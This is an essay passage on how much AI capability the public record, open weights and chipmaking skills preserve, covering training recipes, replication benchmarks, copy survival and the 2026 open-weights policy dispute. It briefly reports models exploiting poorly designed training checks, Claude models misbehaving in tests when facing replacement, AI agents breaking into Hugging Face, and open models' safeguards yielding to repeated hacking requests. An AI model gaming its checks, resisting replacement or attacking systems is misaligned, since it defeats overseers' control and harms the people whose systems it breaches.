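Papers about language models usually describe the network well but often give much less detail about the data mixture, meaning the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material. Developers set these proportions by experiment because intuition is a poor guide. For example, Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models, reports in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that adding scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they might seem like ideal training material. The company attributes this to the papers being too specialised and narrow in style.

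Papers also tend to report only the settings that worked. Hugging Face ran more than 100 trial runs while developing SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion adjustable numbers. The trials and debugging took 161,280 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and the main training run took 276,480, so a budget for the main run alone would have left out 37 percent of the computing.

Some faults are hard to notice. Hugging Face had to restart training SmolLM3 after one trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, because of a bug in the code that split each layer of the network among several chips. Nothing crashed, but the model was learning less than it should have. The team could tell because it had trained a smaller model before, and a team without an earlier model for comparison might have carried on.

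Large clusters of chips have problems that don't appear in small experiments. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them. Engineers need software that saves the model's progress, finds the broken machine and restarts the job. They must also recognise when a fault has corrupted the training without stopping it.

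Lewis Tunstall, who helped write the playbook, goes further in the abstract of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, saying that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. He had an interest in saying so, since he was advertising a lecture on those decisions, but the SmolLM3 figures support him.

### Reproducing research without the authors' code

Several researchers have measured how much these omissions matter. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) described trying to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least three-quarters of its claims with his own program, with some leeway on exact numbers. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5 percent.

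Neither the year of publication nor the release of the authors' code made a detectable difference to Raff's success. He did better when a paper listed its settings and when the authors answered his emails, much as the laser builders needed to talk to someone with a working laser. Readability had the strongest correlation with success, but Raff scored it by how often he had to read a paper before he could implement it, so it was partly a measure of difficulty.

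Most of these papers described something much smaller than a modern language model. Raff classed an algorithm as difficult if it took more than 1,500 lines of code. The core of Megatron-LM, a public program for training large models, has about 93,000 lines.

The spread of GPT-3 is a better guide to large models. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, traces what happened next. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote.

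DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, and Cottier thinks it mainly lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful. For everyone else, the largest obstacle was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of skilled people. Data and ideas mattered much less. Cottier estimates that computing for the whole GPT-3 project, including trial and error, cost $49 million, compared with $6 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Part of the drop came from better chips, and Meta could also use insights and software that others had published since 2020.

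Money could make up for some missing experience. Cottier estimates that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 with about $2 million of computing, because nobody else could have done it with so few failed attempts. With about $10 million, a team of four could have done it if they had two years' combined experience of training models with at least a billion adjustable numbers. These figures are rough, and they don't show the cost for complete beginners, because they assume that even the less experienced team had trained fairly large models before.

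### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test of the same ability for AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on the results. The OpenAI team chose 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference held in 2024. An agent receives a paper and, without looking at the original code, has to write a program that produces the paper's results from a clean start on another machine.

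Each of the 20 papers has a detailed marking scheme that its authors helped to write, and together the schemes contain 8,316 separate requirements. These cover whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. Each requirement is pass or fail, and the final score is a weighted average. A language model does the marking, because a human expert would need tens of hours for each attempt.

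In the main test, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21 percent. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were pursuing doctorates in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers. On three of those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 percent for OpenAI's o1. The o1 agent was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

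Writing plausible code was easier than making it work. With the same set-up, o1 scored 43.4 percent on a version of the test graded only on the code and 24.4 percent on the full version, which also requires the program to run and give the right results.

These scores do not measure the share of each paper's know-how that a reader can recover. A perfect score is unrealistic, because even the authors' own code is often incomplete or has bugs. The test is also easier than rebuilding after an interruption in one important way, because the authors supplied a list of clarifications for each paper. This gave the agents and the human participants some of the help from practitioners that the lost team could no longer provide. The three physicists who designed a bomb for Livermore had similar help from anonymous weapons designers.

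Newer agents score higher. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that their own system, running on the Chinese model GLM-5, scored 33.7 percent, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's coding tool, scored 29.5 percent. They allowed each attempt 24 hours instead of 12 and used a different model to grade the results, so the comparison with 2025 is rough. The best scores on individual papers ranged from about 10 percent, for two papers on reinforcement learning, to 65 percent, for one on statistical inference. Agents may well have improved since. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents completed 13 percent of four-to-eight-hour research assignments without help in March 2026 and 35 percent by October.

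Success also depends heavily on the choice of papers. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had agents reproduce four papers without the authors' code, three times each. The agents matched all 158 claims they recorded. But the agents chose which claims to test and what counted as a match, and three of the four papers are well-known work from 2016 and 2017, so the models had probably seen other people's versions of those methods in training.

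*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a harder set of tasks, in which agents had one hour and one chip for each task. Every agent did worse on more recent papers, and papers about language models were among the hardest. These results suggest that AI may be hard to rebuild from its literature, though the time limit may explain part of the difficulty, since experiments with language models tend to need a lot of computing.

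Agents do far better when they have the code. *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether agents can rerun published research using the original code and data. Its maintainers declared it solved after a researcher paired Claude Opus 4.5 with better software and the maintainers corrected some marking errors. Preserving a working program therefore saves much more effort than preserving a description of it. Neither kind of test shows that agents could choose new research directions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that experts rejected both papers agents wrote on open-ended questions.

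### Logbooks and open recipes

Developers have also begun to publish details that papers used to leave out. When Meta released OPT-175B in 2022, it published the logbook its engineers had kept during training, with more than 100 pages of notes on what broke and what they tried. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines.

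The team also recorded remedies that failed. When the model's error shot up, the engineers usually lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, and went back to an earlier saved copy. They once tried a simpler rule for changing the weights, but switched back when progress stalled. An ordinary paper would probably have left this out, and a beginner might have wasted days trying it.

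Hugging Face later turned this kind of experience into manuals. Its "Ultra-Scale Playbook" explains how to divide training among many chips and draws on more than 4,000 experiments, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. Those experiments used at most 512 chips, so they cannot cover everything that goes wrong on a cluster of 16,000. The Smol Training Playbook covers the choices of design, data and settings. It suggests that two or three people with enough computing power could now do the main training of a model like Llama 3. But it also calls the work "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says that a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that does so every year, which suggests that reading the manual is not enough.

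The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, publishes even more. For its OLMo models it releases the training data, code and logs, along with copies of the weights saved at many points during the run. Someone repeating the run can compare their model with Ai2's at the same stage, which would make a silent fault like the one in SmolLM3 much easier to catch. Ai2 reported in March 2025 that the largest OLMo 2 model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper models, on a set of standard tests. OLMo 3, released that November, added reasoning models.

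The most capable models with detailed public recipes come from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's report on V3 (December 2024) and Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (July 2025) describe the networks, the training schedules and much of the engineering. The reports also show written procedures replacing engineers' judgment, as happened with PCR. The OPT-175B engineers had to decide what to do each time training became unstable, whereas Moonshot published a rule that automatically scales down certain weights when the attention calculation starts to produce very large numbers. Moonshot reported training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error.

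Published methods are useful to other developers. According to Hugging Face, Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3's design. However, Moonshot was already an experienced laboratory, and neither company released its training data.

### What retraining costs

The cost of repeating old AI work has fallen quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 he reported that his public program nanochat could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of standard tests for about $73, in three hours on one rented server with eight chips. The cost fell by a factor of almost 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year. OpenAI never published GPT-2's training data, so Karpathy used open data.

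Part of this fall comes from cheaper and faster chips. The rest comes from algorithmic efficiency, as better methods and data reach the same performance with less computation. Estimates of the pace of improvement vary considerably. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. In early 2025, Amodei suggested a gain of about four times a year.

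Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance could be halving as often as every 5 months or as slowly as every 14. If a training run costs $100 million today and chip prices stay the same, matching its performance in five years would cost about $24,000 at the faster rate and $5 million at the slower one.

The average may also overstate the gain for a small team. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares old and new methods directly. An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times, but in small models Gundlach's team could account for less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from the move to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computation. A group with few chips would therefore gain much less from modern methods than a large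 laboratory does. But the transformer, the source of the largest single gain, would be one of the hardest ideas to lose because it is among the best documented in the field.

All these estimates cover years when thousands of researchers were working. If research stopped, efficiency would stop improving too, and a team that started again after 20 years would have only the published methods to build on. It would also have to pay for its own mistakes. DeepSeek's often-quoted $5.6 million for V3 covers the final training run and excludes earlier research and trials.

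### Data as a separate layer

Public text is plentiful. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has copied web pages and given the copies away since 2008. Hugging Face filtered 96 of Common Crawl's collections to make FineWeb, which contains about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Hugging Face's *Smol, multilingual, long-context reasoner* lists more specialised public collections, such as one with 50 billion tokens of mathematics and another with educational code in 15 programming languages. Filtering matters as much as size, and Hugging Face has also published its filtering methods.

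A team that had to collect the text again could not get all of the same material, because some pages have disappeared and some website owners now refuse AI crawlers. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 percent of pages from 2013 were no longer available ten years later. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, examined a widely used collection of web text and found that within a single year, sites accounting for at least 28 percent of its most important and actively maintained sources had told AI developers not to crawl them.

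Stored copies protect text from these losses, but some datasets contain only links. LAION-5B, a collection used to train image generators, was a list of nearly six billion links to pictures on other people's websites. Whenever one of those pictures is taken down, the usable dataset shrinks, even if thousands of people have the list.

Private data is easier to lose because few copies exist. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors in the early 2020s to help train GPT-3 to follow instructions. They wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts. OpenAI described the procedure but did not release most of the data. Losing that data would not be serious, since the main set of example answers covered only about 13,000 prompts and another team could pay people to write new ones.

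Training environments are a larger investment. An environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a program or using a company's website, with an automatic way to check whether the model succeeded. Designing a good one takes judgment, because models learn to exploit poorly designed checks. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. If a company's environments disappeared, outsiders would know roughly what they had been for but would have to design their own. This would go much faster if they still had capable models to help. DeepSeek says it generated more than 1,800 environments automatically for one of its 2025 models.

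### What laboratories no longer publish

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the size of the network, the main training settings and the proportions of each kind of data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these, citing competition and safety. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 4 and ends by page 5. System cards are mainly about safety, so they can be expected to cover training briefly, but OpenAI has not also published a technical paper like the one on GPT-3 for its leading models since GPT-4.

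In *Publication decisions for large language models*, Cottier anticipated this shift, giving a 70 percent chance that the top three developers would become more closed on average. He also found, however, that researchers at leading companies still had a strong incentive to publish details of their training.

The wider industry has also become less open. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the criteria changed between the two years, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The companies disclosed least about their training data, computing and how people use their models.

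Published weights fill only part of this gap. Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, has released the weights and configuration files of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The files show the network's architecture, but they don't reveal the mix of training data or the experiments that failed.

What a newcomer could rebuild from public material therefore depends on the level of capability:

| Level | What is public | What a new team would have to supply |
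|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Complete working code, settings and substitute data | Less than $100 of computing |
| GPT-3 (2020) | The original paper, Meta's logbook, training software and better data than OpenAI had | A cluster and a few people able to manage a long run |
| OLMo 2 and 3 (2024–2025) | Data, code, logs and saved copies of the weights | A cluster and engineers to run it |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 (2024–2025) | Design, main settings, many engineering methods and the weights | A data mixture, much of the training code and their own trial runs |
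| Leading closed models of 2026 | Test scores, safety results and a general description | Most of the recipe |

More of AI can be rebuilt from the public record as developers publish. Secrets such as OpenAI's method for o1 don't last long while several well-funded companies are working on the same problem and some of them want to publish. If all of them stopped at once, the unpublished methods behind the latest models would survive only in private files and in the memories of people who had used them. A team starting from the public record would have to repeat the research that produced those methods.

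## Why released model weights persist

Some developers that keep their training methods private still publish their finished models' weights. A published model survives as long as at least one complete copy exists, so how long it lasts depends on how many copies people make, where they keep them, and whether they replace copies that fail.

### From release to private disks

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on Hugging Face on 20 April 2026. NVIDIA added the model to its own catalogue the next day, according to its *Kimi-K2.6* (2026). GitCode, a Chinese hosting site, also has a page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*.

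Other people soon published modified versions of Kimi K2.6. Wafer AI's *Kimi-K2.6-NVFP4* stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it takes up less memory on recent Nvidia chips, and Nvidia released a similar version, *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*, on 13 May 2026. *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF*, by a volunteer called ubergarm, offers even smaller files for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Nobody could reconstruct the exact original from these versions, but if every copy of it disappeared, the better versions would preserve most of what the model can do.

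Nobody knows how many complete copies of Moonshot AI's K2.6 exist. Its Hugging Face listing showed 1.79 million downloads, but the site counts requests for files. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, and many users delete it after trying it.

Copies of the weights are easy to keep because the files are small by modern standards. Their size is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the bytes used for each. K2.6 has about one trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot released the K3 weights on 27 July 2026, and the programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives their size as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. They would fit on the same drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second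 connection could download them in about three and a half hours.

Model weights can also be copied repeatedly without getting worse, because a computer can check each copy against a short code calculated from the original file and confirm that it matches the original. In Henrich's model of toolmaking, by contrast, most learners fall short of the person they copy.

### How long the copies last

Suppose that each copy has a 50 percent chance of disappearing every year, independently of the others, and that nobody makes new ones. The chance that a given copy lasts ten years is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of n copies lasts that long is

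1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^n

which is about 9 percent for 100 copies and more than 99.9 percent for 10,000. The table also shows what happens under other assumptions, with the same 50 percent yearly loss for each copy.

| Copies at the start | What happens to them | Chance that one survives ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nobody recopies them | 9% |
| 1,000 | Nobody recopies them | 62% |
| 10,000 | Nobody recopies them | 99.99% |
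| 10,000 | As above, with a 5% yearly chance of an event that destroys every copy | 60% |
| 100 | Owners duplicate each surviving copy once a year | Over 99.999% |
| 3 | An archive checks them monthly and replaces any that are missing | 98% |

A loss rate of 50 percent is deliberately pessimistic. The storage company Backblaze reports that only one or two percent of its hard drives fail each year. Most losses would probably come from owners deleting an old model to make room for a better one. If each copy had a 20 percent chance of being lost each year, the chance that at least one of even 100 neglected copies would survive ten years would be above 99.99 percent.

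Replacing lost copies of a model's weights preserves them much more effectively than starting with more copies. If each copy has a 50 percent chance of being lost each year, doubling the number of copies makes up for only one more year of losses, and 10,000 copies have just a 1 percent chance of leaving a survivor after 20 years. An archive that keeps three copies and replaces missing ones every month fails only if all three disappear in the same month. At the same loss rate, it is about as likely to preserve the weights for ten years as 4,000 people who each download the model and forget about it.

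The formula treats every copy as independent, but losses can be correlated. If 9,900 of the 10,000 copies were on one company's servers and that company deleted them, the chance that any of the other 100 would survive ten years would be only 9 percent. If some event had a 5 percent chance each year of destroying every copy at once, the chance of any copy surviving ten years could not exceed 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, however many copies existed. Such an event is hard to imagine for weights that people keep on unplugged drives in rival countries. A general loss of interest is more plausible, since thousands of owners might delete an outdated model within the same few years. That would mainly threaten old models, which few people would miss.

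### Attempts at withdrawal

Publishers have tried to take weights back several times. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub, where programmers share code, and to Hugging Face, but copies kept circulating. Within days of the leak, the first version of the program llama.cpp was running the smallest model on a laptop. That July Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

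In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published two versions of a model called WizardLM-2. They withdrew them almost immediately, explaining that they had forgotten to test for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded the files put them back online, as the licence allowed. The researchers had also announced a third version but had not yet uploaded it, and outsiders never got it. Delaying the first two versions by a few days would have limited access to them more effectively than withdrawing them did.

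The start-up Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face in August 2024. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until their users pointed them to another copy. Withdrawing a model can inconvenience people who rely on the official source and may deter companies that care about licences, but it did not make any of these models unavailable.

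All three models were popular, however, and people tend to save popular models. If a publisher deletes a little-used model, it may well disappear without anyone recording the loss.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Because released weights are so hard to recall, the best open model sets a minimum for the capability that would survive if developers stopped publishing. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. To calculate the lag on a given day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date when the then-leading model was not significantly better.

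This test favors open models because it lets one catch up without scoring higher. When Epoch required a higher score, the average lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly above the 150 scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Private disks therefore already hold an open model close to the best AI of the previous summer.

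The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, examined only hacking skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests.

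Later evidence suggests that the gap in hacking skills did not keep shrinking. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on Epoch's hacking index at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve quickly, as they did in April 2026.

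### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Supporters and critics of open weights mostly agree that nobody can take back a released model, but disagree about whether that is good. Kimi K3 intensified the argument in July 2026, when it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost and the Trump administration considered restricting open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), officials were also considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another company's model.

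On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published a letter asking the government not to restrict open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face among the first signatories. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that there were 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models are not automatically safe, because attackers can breach or misuse them. They also warned that "premature restrictions" would weaken competition or send innovation abroad (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said open models also help with cybersecurity and let countries control their own AI (Fortune, 2026).

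Many supporters see persistence as an advantage. A hospital or government that keeps its own copy does not depend on a supplier that might change or withdraw the model. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that without such copies, a country could lose a national capability overnight because of a foreign government's decision.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei has called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says he does not want to ban open weights as a category. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes his objection that a developer cannot revoke access to a released model or repair its safeguards. In a post for Anthropic, he also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, arguing that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while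 defending against one would take years. He wants developers to test models rigorously before release and governments to restrict who can get powerful chips.

The evidence is mixed on whether open models help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. AISI found that the safeguards in open models did little to impede its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but usually complied after a few more attempts.

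Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if many small companies run their own models, while Anthropic charges for access to closed ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, says that safety rules for open models could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI's position is especially awkward because it had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, yet the letter it signed defends distillation as an ordinary technique.

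India's chief economic adviser, writing in Mint, opposes a general ban because it could not remove the copies people already have, and because most users are honest. He makes an exception for models that could help design a pathogen. Models already released cannot be recalled, but each more capable release would make designing a pathogen easier still, so conditions on future releases would still be useful.

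Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for waiting before banning open weights. It predicts that governments will ban them soon after the first serious attack, and suggests that this would be early enough for most kinds of criminal misuse. But a ban at that point would only stop new releases, and the attackers would keep the model they had used. Waiting is therefore safe only if the first model capable of a serious attack is not also capable of a catastrophic one. The post concedes that this may not hold for bioterrorism.

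By November, American officials had still not restricted Chinese open models. They were considering requiring companies to disclose their use of these models, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*.

### What a saved copy cannot do

Model weights are useless without software that arranges the numbers into the right network and uses a small vocabulary file to turn text into the units the model was trained on. Someone who kept the weights but lost that file would have great trouble getting sense out of them. Software can also drop support for old files. In August 2023, llama.cpp adopted a new file format and stopped reading older files, although users could convert them or keep an old version of the program. Good engineers could rewrite missing software if they had a description of the network, so archivists would do well to store one with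 the weights.

The hardware to run a model is much harder to get than the storage to keep it. Dell lists four types of server that can run Moonshot AI's K2.6. One has eight Nvidia H200 chips with about 1.1 terabytes of memory between them, too little for the 1.56 terabytes of K3. Someone could keep K3 on a cheap drive but have no machine that can run it at a useful speed. Heavily compressed versions need less memory but make more mistakes. Smaller models are also improving. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a home graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. All of this hardware eventually wears out.

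A model's training data also stops at a fixed date. A copy saved in 2026 and started in 2046 would contain nothing about the years between, and its advice on law, medicine or software could be badly out of date. Users can partly make up for this by giving it newer documents. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. The model could work from the fixes, so its training data did not need to cover those flaws.

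The weights also don't contain the recipe for a successor. Further training can make an open model much better at a particular job, and the makers of the coding tool Cursor built their Composer 2 model this way from a version of Kimi. Astral Codex Ten therefore goes a little too far in concluding that people with an open model "can use it but not improve upon it". But training a substantially more capable general model would still require a large new run and the judgment to plan it.

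Some developers release part of the training recipe along with the weights. Moonshot, for example, published K3 with a detailed technical report and three pieces of training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). A saved model can also help its owners write training code and produce data, so weights may preserve more of the ability to build AI than they directly contain.

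### Closed weights

A company with a closed model may have thousands of copies on servers in several countries, but it can order all of them deleted. For the model's survival, they count as little more than one copy. Engineers would still have to find backups and the intermediate versions saved during training, and the company could not erase a stolen copy. The LLaMA leak showed how quickly restricted weights can become public.

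Users can lose access to a closed model without anyone deleting it. On 12 June 2026 the American government told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The shutdown was temporary because Anthropic still had the weights.

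Deactivating a model does not necessarily delete its weights. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, relays a report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told journalists that the model behind the Hugging Face attack had been "deactivated permanently". This means OpenAI does not intend to run the model again, but it may still have the weights. The same post discusses a bill in Congress that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. Such a requirement could not work for an open model, because its developer does not control the computers that run it.

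The leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If OpenAI deleted GPT-4, outsiders could not restore it, so they could no longer study or use it. They would still have access to its level of capability, because DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, scores 133 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

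In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of any it later used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because some users are attached to particular models and researchers can learn from old ones. Some Claude models had also behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and a promise not to delete them might make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic also thought models might have interests of their own.

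Storing a few terabytes for each model costs Anthropic very little. Keeping every old model available to users would cost far more, and the company did not promise to do that. Its later constitution for Claude allows exceptions to preserving weights in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete a model, and says the company will try to preserve them even if it closes. Outsiders cannot check that the files are intact, and if Anthropic went bankrupt, the files' survival would depend on whoever took over its servers.

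## Chips and the skills needed to make them

Unlike model weights, chips wear out, and only a few firms with practised teams can make the best ones. This makes chips the part of AI capability most like nuclear weapons. Without the makers, the owner of a stock of chips or an arsenal can keep it working for years but cannot add to it. Chipmaking skill is less likely to be lost than bomb design, however, because tens of thousands of engineers practise it every day, while the United States never had more than about eighty experienced weapons designers.

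### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design in a set of computer files. A chip factory, or fab, builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For the finest layers, it uses a lithography machine that prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Inside each one, a laser hits microscopic drops of tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning them into plasma that gives off the light. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machine directs it with mirrors instead of lenses.

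ASML spent more than 20 years developing the light source for its EUV machines with the American firm Cymer, which it later bought, and the German laser maker TRUMPF, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors and, according to Jacobs in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, is the only company that can. Thousands of suppliers contribute to each machine, and much of their knowledge is in their employees' heads, so a spy who obtained every drawing at ASML would still not know how Zeiss coats a mirror.

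Fabs are just as concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, and nearly all of its newest generation in Taiwan, according to CNBC figures relayed by UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*. Making chips on a wafer takes hundreds of steps, which engineers keep adjusting until enough of the chips work. They learn to do this on particular machines, so engineers at another fab cannot simply follow their notes.

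An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The processor and memory are then packaged together on a common base with thousands of tiny connections. TSMC does most of this packaging, so losing its Taiwanese sites would disrupt both processor manufacturing and packaging.

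The skills needed to run data centres are the least concentrated, because many companies and universities run clusters of AI chips, but some faults still need an expert. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training run on 32,000 chips in which software handled many breakdowns automatically. But 37 interruptions came from machines producing wrong numbers. Engineers traced these interruptions to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days.

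### How often AI chips fail

Many people say that about 9 percent of AI chips fail each year. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) attributes this figure to the data scientist David Bader, who puts the rate for ordinary processors at about 5 percent. Zeoli (2026) argues in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that the 9 percent figure comes from a misreading of Meta's Llama 3 paper.

Meta blamed 148 of its 419 unexpected interruptions on faulty chips and another 72 on their memory. That makes 220 faults among 16,384 chips in 54 days, or about nine a year for every hundred chips. But an interruption does not always mean a dead chip. Many memory faults disappear after a restart because the chip replaces bad rows of memory with spare ones, and one faulty chip can stop a job more than once. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the cluster still spent more than 90 percent of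 its time on useful training.

Counts of replaced chips give much lower rates. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a university system in Illinois. They followed its 448 Nvidia A100 chips for 895 days and its 608 newer H100s for 146 days. The logs recorded 16,642 serious errors, but the operators replaced only six chips. The annual replacement rates were 0.36 percent for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s.

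Commercial clusters probably replace chips at higher rates than these, because Delta's chips averaged only 51 and 41 percent utilisation and its H100s were new. Six replacements are also too few for a precise estimate. The true rate for the H100s could plausibly be between 0.1 and 3 percent.

Older hardware failed much sooner. The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 18,688 graphics chips and ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a finding that Titan's chips lasted about 2.8 years on average, and therefore assumes that 30 percent of the world's computing stock wears out each year. But the chips that replaced the failed ones lasted much longer, which suggests that the first batch was unusually poor.

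### How long owners keep them

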